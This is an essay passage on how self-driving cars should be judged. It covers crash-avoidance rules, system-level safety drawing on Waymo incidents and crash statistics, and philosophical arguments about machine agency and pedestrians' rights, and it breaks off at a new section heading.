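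Hölzer mainly complains that nobody in the debate speaks for the engineers. Paulo and Kirchmair present their book partly as a conversation between two fictional professors, and Hölzer adds a third character, an engineer called Technico. Technico points out that cars can't reliably tell people's age or social status, and can't always count the people in front of them. Swerving adds uncertainty, because other people may react unpredictably and a car that leaves the road may roll over. Hölzer concludes that cars should brake by default, and not swerve, until makers can manage these uncertainties.

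He finds support in UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane while a human stays ready to take over. It allows a swerve only if three conditions hold: the swerve is at least as safe for occupants and other road users as braking, it doesn't cause a collision with anyone in the car's new path, and it doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. Under these conditions, the car in the three-option example would brake in its lane, because steering part-way could hit the cyclist and swerving into the barrier is more dangerous for the passenger than braking. Raising the pedestrian's risk from 6 to 7.5 per cent wouldn't change this, so the regulation leads to the same manoeuvre as Lawlor's case against swerving.

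Hölzer argues that Paulo and Kirchmair's own rules also support braking, since it reduces risk and limits interference. He adds that most dilemmas would arise because somebody broke the traffic rules, and that it seems wrong to make law-abiding people suffer for it. In the survey whose figures he disputes, 53.1 per cent of people preferred to spare those who obeyed the rules, even when they could choose equal treatment.

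Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the article as a doctoral student and says the views are his own. A braking rule is convenient for a carmaker because it is easier to build, test and defend in court than a system that chooses whom to endanger. This convenience doesn't make the argument wrong, and Davnall reached a similar conclusion from the physics of tyres.

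The rule may still be too simple for German law, which requires cars to brake or swerve according to the risks. Braking by default fits that wording only if the car can still swerve when that is clearly safer. Krügel and co-authors object more broadly that "hitting the brakes" can't answer the ethical questions about how cars distribute risk in regular traffic. In their representative survey in Germany, participants wanted more than simple collision avoidance, and some were willing to take on risk themselves to benefit other road users.

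The default also doesn't help with the case Kirchmair uses to test the law, in which a car can no longer stop and will hit five people unless it turns towards one. Most German legal scholars think the constitution's guarantee of human dignity forbids programming the car to turn. Kirchmair replies that the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights doesn't forbid it, and that a state's duty to protect life may even support it. Hölzer would presumably say that such cases are too rare and too uncertain to legislate for. But the car will still either turn or go straight, and if parliament hasn't decided which it should do, someone at the manufacturer will have made that decision.

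## The view that the whole fleet and road system should be judged

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash on US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge, on a rainy morning in October 2025. A routing error had sent a Waymo car onto the freeway. Waymo hadn't cleared that car for freeways, so it stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, on a stretch with no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it safely, but an SUV that tried to do the same hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck crashed through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain.

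Stopping is usually cautious, and the car had few good options once it was on the freeway. The causes included the routing software, the rule for what a car does when it can't go on, and a ramp with nowhere to pull over. Judging only the car's manoeuvre at the moment it stopped would miss most of what went wrong. System-level evaluation judges the fleet together with its roads, operators, makers and laws, and treats any single decision as one contribution to the result.

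### Why a car can't be safe on its own

*Self-Driving Cars and Engineering Ethics* (Borenstein, Herkert and Miller, 2017) uses "system level" narrowly for cars interacting with everyone else on the road, and broadly for the whole industry and its dealings with regulators, police, customers and the public.

Their first example involves only two cars, exactly side by side, one trying to leave a crowded highway and the other trying to join it. If both makers tell their cars to give way, neither may move over, and if both tell them to go first, the cars may collide. Rival companies must therefore agree on a rule that gives one car priority, and somebody must enforce it. The first car also has a human driver who may take the wheel without warning. Nobody can therefore judge the safety of the second car's driving policy by studying that car alone.

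Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione draw on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars* (2021). Leveson thinks the safety of software should not be analysed separately from the system that uses it. For example, a routine that makes a car stop and ask a remote worker for help is safe only if a worker answers in time. Holstein and colleagues also raise questions of cost and maintenance, such as whether a company may choose cheaper sensors that work less well in rain, and how long it may keep running cars with outdated sensors.

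Sweden's parliament adopted the road-safety approach known as Vision Zero in 1997, with the long-term goal of no deaths or serious injuries on the roads. Its planners assume people will keep making mistakes, and try to design roads where those mistakes aren't fatal. They base speed limits on what a human body can survive: about 30 km/h where cars may hit pedestrians, 50 where cars may hit each other side-on, and 70 where they may collide head-on. Road users must still obey the rules, but if people keep getting hurt, those who design and run the system have to change it.

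Zipper (2026) points out in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that Americans are several times more likely to die in a crash than people in other rich countries. Almost all the drivers in those countries are human too, so much of the difference must come from roads, speeds, vehicles and how much people drive.

Judging the Santa Monica crash this way means also considering the speed limit and the parking, since the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. According to Understanding AI, the limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone lay only 40 feet away. Extending the zone would have slowed the car by just 2 mph, from 17 to 15. Keeping parents from double-parking at drop-off might have done more, and would also protect children from human drivers.

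One worry is that nobody will answer for a crash to which everybody contributed. Borenstein and colleagues respond with rules drafted by a group of computing professionals and ethicists. Under these rules, everyone who designs, develops or deploys a system shares responsibility for its foreseeable effects. They must also make a reasonable effort to consider the wider system in which people will use it. For example, an engineer writing the routine that asks for help ought to find out how many people will be on duty to answer. The rules are not precise enough for a court to use in dividing damages.

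### A blackout and a school bus

Borenstein and colleagues also asked what would happen if the equipment that controls a junction failed. American drivers usually treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but that works only if they all know and follow the custom. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across a third of the city.

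Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, reports that Waymo's cars treated dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff first. The requests came in faster than the staff could clear them. Several cars stood at the same junctions with their hazard lights blinking while other drivers honked and cut around them. Waymo later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that night, and none of them crashed.

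It is sensible for a confused car to stop and ask for help, but if many cars in a fleet do this at once, there can be too few staff to answer them. In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, each car sends two requests an hour, and each request takes a minute to answer. A staff of 27 can just keep up. If a blackout raises the rate to 20 requests per car per hour, the company needs 267 people. Testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal this problem. Policy-level evaluation would reveal part of it, because it considers what happens when every car does the same thing, but it would not cover staffing, which isn't part of a driving policy.

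The school-bus violations in Austin, Texas, involved a mistake by a remote worker. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after Texas officials said its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall did not fully fix the problem, as Koopman noted in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. In January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB found that an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

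The car had already stopped correctly when the agent gave it the wrong answer. The system also has a design fault, because one mistaken answer can undo a correct stop near children. Waymo could require a second check or give its agents better video. Other vehicles also passed the bus, which is a separate problem that no change to Waymo's software will fix.

### Safety cases and positive risk balance

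Before a fleet starts running, its developer can set out a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo says that the main claim in its own safety case is the "absence of unreasonable risk". The company breaks the possible hazards down into types, sets a criterion for accepting each, and gathers evidence that the cars meet it. For a stopped school bus, a simplified argument might look like this:

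- **Main claim:** the car stays where it is until the bus has finished loading.
- **Supporting claims:** the sensors recognise the stop arm, the planner holds the car still, a remote agent can't release it by mistake, and each software update preserves all of this.
- **Evidence:** track tests, simulations, records of agents' answers, and a repeat of the tests after every update.

This kind of argument covers parts of the system that a study of manoeuvres leaves out, and the January incident would count as evidence against the third supporting claim. But the developer usually writes the argument and chooses the criteria. Reviewers can check whether the evidence meets a criterion, but deciding that a risk is reasonable is a moral judgement about other people's safety.

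*Positive risk balance* is a simpler standard. The German ethics commission of 2017 held that the state may approve automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving:

expected harm with the fleet < expected harm without it

A country where annual deaths fell from 100 to 60 would easily meet the standard of positive risk balance. Under Vision Zero, the remaining 60 deaths would still be failures that need correcting. The two standards are compatible, because a government could use positive risk balance to decide whether to allow self-driving cars on the road and Vision Zero to decide what to improve afterwards.

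The inequality compares total harm, whereas most safety studies measure harm per mile. Suppose self-driving taxis have 80 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. They will reduce total crashes only if more than one in five of their miles replaces a human-driven mile. Zipper reports that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is driven without passengers. At that rate, each passenger mile takes two vehicle miles, so more than two in five passenger miles must replace miles that people would have driven in their own cars.

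The effect of Waymo's service on total crashes depends on which trips it replaces. Waymo's claim that overall driving would have to rise by more than 80 per cent before the service caused a net increase therefore doesn't follow. If all its passengers would otherwise have taken the train, total crashes would rise from the first mile. If its cars replaced every human driver, driving could increase almost fivefold before crashes returned to their old level.

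### What the crash comparisons show

The evidence on crashes per mile is strong for one company, Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covered 56.7 million driverless miles. It compared Waymo's crash reports with police records for similar vehicles and roads in the same places, and found no statistically significant increase in any of 11 crash types. Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

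In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. People often don't report minor crashes, but self-driving car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. To compare the cars fairly with human drivers, the researchers read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

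In the table, a ratio of 0.32 means Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and a range that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

| Crashes | Waymo's own count of injury crashes, to June 2026 | IIHS ratio for reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 82% fewer than expected | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| At junctions or side-on | 15, against 404 expected | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
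| Front-to-rear | 88, against 169 expected | 0.30 (0.19–0.47) |
| With pedestrians | 7, against 93 expected | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| With cyclists | 9, against 65 expected | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| With motorcyclists | 8, against 43 expected | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) |

For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a ratio of 0.19 (interval 0.11 to 0.32), close to Waymo's own result. The IIHS figures also varied by city. Compared with the human rate, Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

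The two sources seem to conflict on cyclists. The IIHS ratio is based on only three crashes, so it is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. Waymo's figure is based on more data. Its cars had nine crashes where its benchmark predicted 65, a reduction of between 74 and 94 per cent if the benchmark is exact. But the benchmark rate of cyclist crashes per mile is almost five times the rate for human drivers in the IIHS data. Waymo adjusts for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense. Both adjustments are reasonable, but the size of the benefit to cyclists depends heavily on them.

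Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used federal reports from every operator to compare how often a crash injured someone. Among the more serious crashes, the share with an injury was 28 per cent for driverless cars and 66 per cent for human-driven ones. Leaving out empty cars raised the driverless share to 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. That figure covers only what happens once there has been a crash, so it can't be applied to Waymo's overall safety advantage. Waymo points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were 82 per cent below the benchmark.

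The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it doesn't make a fleet "safe". Waymo's cars are newer than most, which may also affect the comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises insurance data that help control for vehicle age. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the latest cars.

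Neither Waymo's comparison nor the IIHS one covers freeways. Waymo also counts only crashes in which something touches its car, because police records leave out human-driven vehicles that cause a crash without being hit. Waymo's comparison is fair in that respect, but it omits the crash on US 101 that sent a truck over a railing. Such harm matters especially in a system-level evaluation, because a stopped car can endanger people without touching them.

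### Why deaths are harder to compare

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. If a fleet's true death rate is λ per mile, the chance that it drives N miles without a death is

chance of no deaths = e^(−λN)

This equals 5 per cent when λN is about 3. If a fleet drives N miles without a death, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident that its death rate is below 3/N. Showing at that confidence level that its rate is below a human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles would require 250 million miles without a death.

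The American rate has since fallen to an estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025 (NHTSA, 2026), which raises the requirement to about 273 million miles. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99, while *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the nonprofit National Safety Council, gives 1.12 for the first six months. Even a fleet with a fifth of the 2025 human death rate would have a 45 per cent chance of failing the test by having at least one death in 273 million miles.

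Zipper reports that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by the time they had driven about 127 million miles, and that they directly caused neither. Understanding AI describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car that was turning into a parking lot. The impact threw him into the path of another car, and he died in hospital.

Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that two fatal crashes in 127 million miles is worse than the American average of one death per 80 million. But the national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles are involved, while Waymo's counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars. The IIHS data are more comparable. They show that human drivers on non-freeway roads in Waymo's areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles, compared with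 about 1.6 for Waymo. But because Waymo's rate is based on only two crashes, its interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 5.7, so the true rate could be a tenth of the human rate or more than double it.

Software updates make the problem worse. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after each major update, because the new version may drive differently. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month. At that pace, a new version would take 16 months to cover 273 million miles, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then. Waymo combines data from all its versions, which gives a more precise average but could hide a recent decline.

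### The case for moving quickly

NHTSA's figures for 2025 imply about 36,600 road deaths, or 100 a day. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argues that people demand flawless machines while accepting those deaths as part of daily travel, and that this double standard causes deaths. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association makes a similar complaint in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. If self-driving cars could take over a tenth of American driving and halve the deaths per mile, each year of delay would mean about 1,800 more deaths. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that found releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

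The argument is strong if the cars replace human driving, if they stay as safe in new places, and if a serious failure won't set the technology back. Teoh and colleagues note that Uber and Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, each ended its self-driving programme after one notorious crash. Expanding carefully could therefore save more lives in the long run, but that doesn't justify waiting for proof that the cars reduce deaths, which may take years.

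Judging the whole system also means comparing self-driving cars with other ways of travelling. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that expanding railways might be more practical, and note that Japan's Shinkansen had run for fifty years with no reported accidental deaths. Waymo replies that private money pays for its cars, so society can support them without giving up other safety measures. That is true of the cars, but cities still have to decide who gets road space and priority at junctions. Borenstein and colleagues cite a warning by Mladenovic and McPherson that automated traffic control could put cars ahead of pedestrians. Pedestrians could then wait longer at crossings, and crash data would not include those delays.

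### When the total falls and pedestrian deaths rise

Suppose a city of a million people introduces a self-driving fleet. Annual road deaths fall from 100 to 60, but pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 25. The fleet has a positive risk balance, and most people would be reluctant to give up a change that saves 40 lives a year.

How much each person gains or loses depends on how they travel. Suppose everyone walks the same amount, but 200,000 people never ride in a car. Their annual risk of death rises from 20 to 25 in a million, while the risk for the other 800,000, who walk and ride, falls from 120 to about 69. The city can tell those 800,000 that they are safer overall, even though walking has become more dangerous. But the people who only walk are worse off, judged by the risks they face beforehand, and about one more of them will die each year.

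The city therefore owes those 200,000 people a justification, and the lower total isn't enough if another version of the fleet would have spared them. Suppose the cars could brake harder for pedestrians, but this would cause more rear-end collisions.

| Deaths a year | Before the fleet | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 35 | 43 |
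| Total | 100 | 60 | 63 |

The second version leaves people who only walk no worse off than before, and the risk to everyone else is still only about 74 in a million, but three more people die each year than with the first version. Someone who wants to minimise deaths would choose the first version, and could argue that 20 pedestrian deaths is the number human drivers happened to cause, not a level anyone was entitled to. That is a serious objection, but the second version still seems easier to defend because nobody has to accept extra danger to make other people's journeys safer. If slowing down near crossings would bring pedestrian deaths back to 20, and the only drawback were longer journeys for passengers, the first version would be very hard to justify.

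The city should check how much people walk before drawing any conclusion. If safer streets had encouraged everyone to walk 50 per cent more, 25 deaths would mean that walking was less dangerous per mile than before, and the rise in deaths would not be evidence of unfairness.

The city might also fail to notice a real shift, because the number of deaths varies by chance from year to year. Even if the true average stayed at 20 pedestrian deaths a year, about one year in six would have 25 or more. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a regulator that tracked them separately for pedestrians, cyclists and passengers could detect a shift sooner. The regulator would also need to know how many miles each fleet drives, which American companies don't have to report.

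## Does it matter that no person is driving?

Nobody was inside the Waymo car that struck the child in Santa Monica. If a person had been driving, people could have asked whether she had noticed the school and why she was doing 17 mph past a double-parked SUV. Those questions assume that a driver has duties and can fail to meet them. Someone who judges cars only by their results doesn't need that assumption, because a broken leg is equally bad whoever causes it. Anyone who thinks a car must not run over one person to save two will find it harder to do without. Foot's strict duty not to injure people, for example, has to be somebody's duty, and it is unclear whose it is if a self-driving car is more like a falling tree than like a driver.

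### A car that can do no wrong

In a 2017 chapter, *When Robots Should Do The Wrong Thing*, the philosophers Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that machines have no duties at all. Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, describes the scale they use. At one end are the deliberate acts of human beings, at the other are natural disasters such as earthquakes, and they place autonomous machines nearer to the earthquakes. Their argument has four steps:

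1. An agent must be able to act intentionally.
2. Acting intentionally means acting for a reason.
3. Acting for a reason requires a belief, a desire or a similar attitude.
4. Such attitudes require conscious experience, which machines lack, at least for now.

The "belief" in Thornton's planner would not count, because it is only a set of probabilities that nobody experiences. On this view, a car cannot deserve praise or blame, and its actions can be judged only by how well or badly they turn out. It would therefore be best if machines always did whatever produced the most good, including things a person must not do.

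Talbot and colleagues don't immediately take this as permission to build harm-minimising cars, because the people who build machines do have duties. They find it hard to see how it is less wrong for an engineer to design a machine that will kill a woman called Agatha than to kill her himself.

Self-driving cars rarely fit that example. An engineer who trains a network on pedestrians at crossings, and never thinks about people who cross elsewhere, has not designed a machine to kill anyone. Woollard notes that Talbot and colleagues concentrate on deliberate programming, and that it is unclear how they view someone who merely fails to prevent a violation. In cars that learn to drive from data, such failures are probably the more common problem.

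Talbot and colleagues also suggest that engineers may sometimes ignore rights because conflicts between rights and the greater good will be so rare. Francis and Karhu (2023) illustrate this idea in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*. Suppose it is wrong to kill one person to cure a billion headaches. The objection to imposing a risk might still shrink faster than the risk itself, while the value of a possible benefit shrinks in proportion to its probability. It could then be acceptable to impose a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone for a 1 in 10,000 chance of curing the headaches. By the same reasoning, an engineer could ignore people's rights in a situation that a car has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of encountering.

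Francis and Karhu doubt that reasons against harming and reasons for helping differ in this way. They also point out that a company programs a whole fleet. If it sells 100,000 cars, on average ten of them will meet the situation, and the chance that none ever will is about 0.0045 per cent. Even in a fleet of 4,000, roughly the size of Waymo's, there is about a one in three chance that at least one car will meet it. The argument might therefore excuse someone who builds a single car, but it does little to excuse a manufacturer.

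### Agents without experience

Semler (2025) names several other philosophers who deny that machines can be moral agents because machines lack consciousness. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, rejects that requirement. He counts something as an intentional agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both together. For example, a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen and wants some goes to the kitchen.

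List thinks companies can meet these conditions too. Economists explain what a firm does by treating it as an agent pursuing profit. If they can't explain its behaviour in any other way, he argues, they have a provisional reason to believe the firm really is an agent. A self-driving car probably passes the same test. Its software estimates where everyone is, scores the possible outcomes and steers accordingly, and a cyclist can best predict what the car will do from what it has detected and where it is going.

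Responsibility takes more than this. List requires an agent to have enough information about its choices and enough control over them, and to be able to judge them right or wrong and respond to those judgements. He thinks a well-organised company can do this, since people can challenge its decisions with moral reasons and get reasons back. He thinks no machine yet meets the standard, but that one could in principle. A planner that loses 50 points for failing to yield is applying a judgement made by whoever set the penalty, and has not itself judged that failing to yield is wrong.

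List therefore agrees with Talbot and colleagues that the cars now on the road are not morally responsible for anything, but they disagree about what could change that. Talbot and colleagues hold that a car without conscious experience could never acquire duties, however well it reasoned. List thinks it could, although it still wouldn't matter for its own sake, because he reserves that status for beings with at least the potential for consciousness.

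List has a practical reason for taking machine responsibility seriously. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. List thinks treating the company itself as responsible might have closed this gap, and that self-driving cars could create similar gaps. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can bear responsibility themselves or if legal representatives take it on in full. Failing that, he suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for any harm even if nobody can prove they were at fault.

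*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that demanding moral machines is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. A car held responsible would also need money to pay its fines, which would have to come from the company that runs it, so an injured pedestrian might notice little difference between suing the car and suing the company. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, an engineer's account (Sifakis, 2026), separates accountability from the question of whether a system understands the norms that govern it. That separation is sensible, because who pays for a collision doesn't determine whether the car should have stopped.

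### What the pedestrian keeps when the driver goes

Woollard's account of harm helps answer that question without requiring us to decide first whether cars are agents. It begins with two cases in which a man called Bob has a poisonous snakebite and will die unless he reaches hospital quickly. In the first, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can get past in time only by pushing it down a slope, where it will crush a trapped man called Victor. In the second, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but the delay would kill him. Most people think Bob must not push the boulder but may drive past the rolling one, even though in both cases he can survive only if Victor dies.

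Woollard explains the difference by what it takes for something to belong to a person. A laptop is hardly a woman's own if anyone may use it whenever they like. It is hardly her own either if she has to type up strangers' work on it whenever that would help them more than it would cost her. Her body needs both kinds of protection too:

- A constraint against doing harm protects her from *causal imposition*, in which someone else's behaviour reaches into what is hers and affects it against her wishes.
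- A permission to allow harm protects her from *normative imposition*, in which someone else's needs oblige her to put her body or belongings at their service.

Neither the constraint against doing harm nor the permission to allow it is absolute. When Bob pushes the boulder, he imposes causally on Victor. A duty to block the rolling boulder would impose normatively on Bob. The constraint therefore depends on something about the victim, and the permission depends on something about the agent.

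Replacing the driver with software directly affects only one side of this. A pedestrian's body belongs to her whatever is coming towards her. Woollard supports this point by comparing two cases. In her earlier case, Hospital Driverless Car, the car must stop for a trapped pedestrian even though its passenger will then die. Hospital Trolley is the same except that a human driver is at the controls and the trapped person is on the track. Woollard thinks that the driver must stop too.

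One person dies either way, so counting deaths gives no reason to stop. The natural explanation in the trolley case is that going on would do harm, while stopping would only allow it, and Woollard thinks the simplest account of the car is the same. Francis and Karhu mention a harsher example from Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, in which a community fits its ambulances with an automatic braking system that nobody can override. The system will not stop for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to the deaths of more than one person on board. Using such a system seems wrong, even though more people would survive.

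A rule consequentialist can accept these verdicts for a different reason. If cars sometimes drove over people who couldn't get out of the way, nobody could use a road with confidence, and the practice might lead to more deaths than it prevented. The hospital cases therefore don't prove that doing harm matters in itself. But they count against the idea that the constraint no longer applies when no person is driving, since even people who justify it by its results would want to keep it.

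### The empty car as rescuer

The other half of Woollard's account changes a lot. Keeling describes a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving the crowd. Keeling thinks requiring the car to intervene would be too demanding.

Woollard asks who would bear the demand to intervene. A human driver would have to kill someone and put her own body in the way, but an empty car has no life to lose, and its body does not belong to it in the way hers does. The programmers would not have to do anything extra, since they must give the car some response to such situations anyway. The owner would lose the use of a vehicle, but people have much weaker permission to withhold their property than their bodies. A society could make such rescues a condition of letting cars on the road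 if people agreed that intervening was permissible, the law protected those involved and the engineering was manageable.

Woollard sets aside the separate question of whether the car may kill the motorcyclist. The motorcyclist has a claim against being run over, just as the pedestrians do, so the case is easier if the empty car can shield the crowd and wreck only itself. A human driver might be free not to shield the crowd, but it is hard to find anyone with a good reason for an empty taxi not to do so, and empty taxis are common.

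If the car has a passenger, the rescue puts her in danger. She isn't being asked to do anything, so she can't object that the duty to help is too demanding. Woollard thinks the old permission becomes a constraint on others, who must not put someone at risk by using the vehicle she is in. The passenger's position then resembles that of the man in a variation on the footbridge case, where he is inside a heavy metal sphere whose weight would stop the trolley.

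| Protection | Human driver | Empty self-driving car | Self-driving car with a passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outside must not be run over | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| No duty to make a dangerous rescue | Holds, because the driver's body is her own | Mostly disappears; the owner has a weaker claim over the car | Becomes the passenger's claim against being put in danger |

A theory that considers only individual choosers would miss this result. If engineers asked only what a good driver would do and programmed the car to do the same, even an empty car would be allowed to do what drivers are allowed to do only to protect themselves.

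### How much convention can decide

To defend the pedestrian's protection, Woollard still has to explain why a car differs from rain, which drenches people without violating anyone's rights. One answer is that people can do harm through objects, even while sitting still. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man on a train that is taking him to rescue five people. The man sees someone on the track and chooses not to pull the cord that would stop the train. Quinn thought the man does harm because he controls the train and intends it to keep going.

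Woollard finds counterexamples in both directions. Suppose a man sees a log rolling towards his enemy and gleefully chooses not to block it, though he easily could. He has control and intention, but he only allows the harm. A driver who freezes while her car skids into a pedestrian intends nothing, but people still say that she hit him. Woollard thinks this is because they treat a car as an extension of its driver's body. People have had a century of practice with cars, and can tell whose act a collision was without being able to state the principle.

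Nobody has quite that relation to a self-driving car. The passenger chose the destination, the operator sent the car, the maker trained it, and a remote worker may have responded to its latest request for guidance. Woollard concludes that existing concepts may not determine whose act a collision is. Society may need a convention that either names someone who counts as doing what the car does or treats the car itself as if it were an agent. Sven Nyholm offers one model, in which the car acts as a subordinate in a team and the humans who supervise it and can switch it off are responsible.

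This may concede too much. Woollard writes that the constraint applies once such a practice is in place, which suggests that it doesn't apply before. If so, a pedestrian run over by a self-driving car before the convention was settled would have had no complaint of this kind. A country could also adopt a convention under which nobody counts as doing what its cars do.

Woollard does not think every convention is equally good, and explicitly rejects one under which no constraint applies. But the reply needs a firmer basis than a preference among conventions, and Woollard's own theory contains one. People's bodies belonged to them before anybody invented the car. That gives others a reason to adopt some convention that protects pedestrians, much as the danger of head-on collisions gives people a reason to agree on a side of the road. Countries can choose the side, but head-on collisions would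 be harmful whatever they chose. Unlike a claim against a raincloud, a claim against a car also isn't empty, because people can build cars that stop.

Part of the pedestrian's protection needs no new convention. If a company releases a car that can detect her and stop, but has set it to drive on, the company's staff have acted, and they are agents on any theory. Convention has a larger role in dividing responsibility among passenger, operator and maker, and in settling what rescues to require of empty cars. Woollard's concession seems right on those points.

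### Handing the act to a machine

Even if the constraint ultimately binds the people behind the car, they might hope to escape it by having a machine act for them. Suppose that pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong because of something about the person who pushes, such as a willingness to use him as a tool. A robot has no such attitude, so on this view a city could station robots on its footbridges, and they would be allowed to push people in cases where citizens would not.

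Woollard's division helps show where the mistake is. The objection to pushing the man may depend partly on the pusher, but it also rests on the man's claim over his own body, which is the same whoever or whatever pushes him. The officials who station the robots also know what the robots are for.

Francis and Karhu give a better argument for a similar-sounding conclusion. They reject what they call the Reduction to Acts Thesis, the view that people may program a machine to do something in a given situation if and only if an impartial human would be permitted to do it there. One of their counterexamples is a police robot that responds to any kidnapping with immediate lethal force, killing both hostages and kidnappers. If everyone knew the robot would do this, there would probably be no kidnappings, so it might be permissible to program the robot this way, but not for an officer to order the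 same response to a real kidnapping.

Their other main argument doesn't depend on deterrence. Three unconscious patients with different blood types have a disease that will kill two of them and spare the third. A drug would reverse this, curing the two and killing the one who would have lived. Francis and Karhu compare what people may do at different times:

- A doctor who knows which patient would survive would be killing that patient to save two others. Most people balk at this.
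- A doctor who doesn't know may give the drug, because it cuts each patient's risk of death from two thirds to one third.
- An engineer who programs a robot beforehand doesn't know either, so the engineer may have the robot give the drug later, even though by then anybody could find out who will die.

To support the second judgement, they divide the drug into three drugs that each affect one patient. Giving the first patient his own drug halves his risk and affects nobody else, so it seems permissible. The same is true for the other two patients, and giving all three drugs has the same effect as giving the original one.

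Johann Frick, another philosopher, denies that people can avoid a moral demand by dividing an act into stages. He thinks every stage, even one that a machine carries out, must be justifiable to each person when it happens. In his example, a machine picks ten paralysed children out of a hundred by lottery and performs lethal experiments on them to cure the other ninety. Francis and Karhu reply that no human acts when the machine does, so only the earlier decision to start it needs a justification. They accept that starting it may be wrong, but they think it would be wrong because the machine kills children to use their bodies.

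They also face a practical puzzle. If it is right to program the medical robot, but wrong to give the drug once the victim's identity is known, a doctor at the bedside apparently ought to switch the robot off. They suggest either limiting their claim to cases where nobody can intervene later, or treating the program like a fair lottery whose result people should respect. The limited claim would still cover a half-second crash, which leaves no time to intervene. But Woollard's hospital case might unfold slowly enough for a remote worker to stop the car, and programming the car to drive on would not relieve that worker of a duty to stop it.

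In the medical case, even a human doctor may give the drug as long as she doesn't know who will die, so it is this ignorance that makes the difference. Having no driver matters here because it moves the decision to a time when nobody knows who the victims will be. But the patients also have equal chances of being killed or saved, while people who only walk and people who mostly ride do not.

### Robots and repairmen in a coal mine

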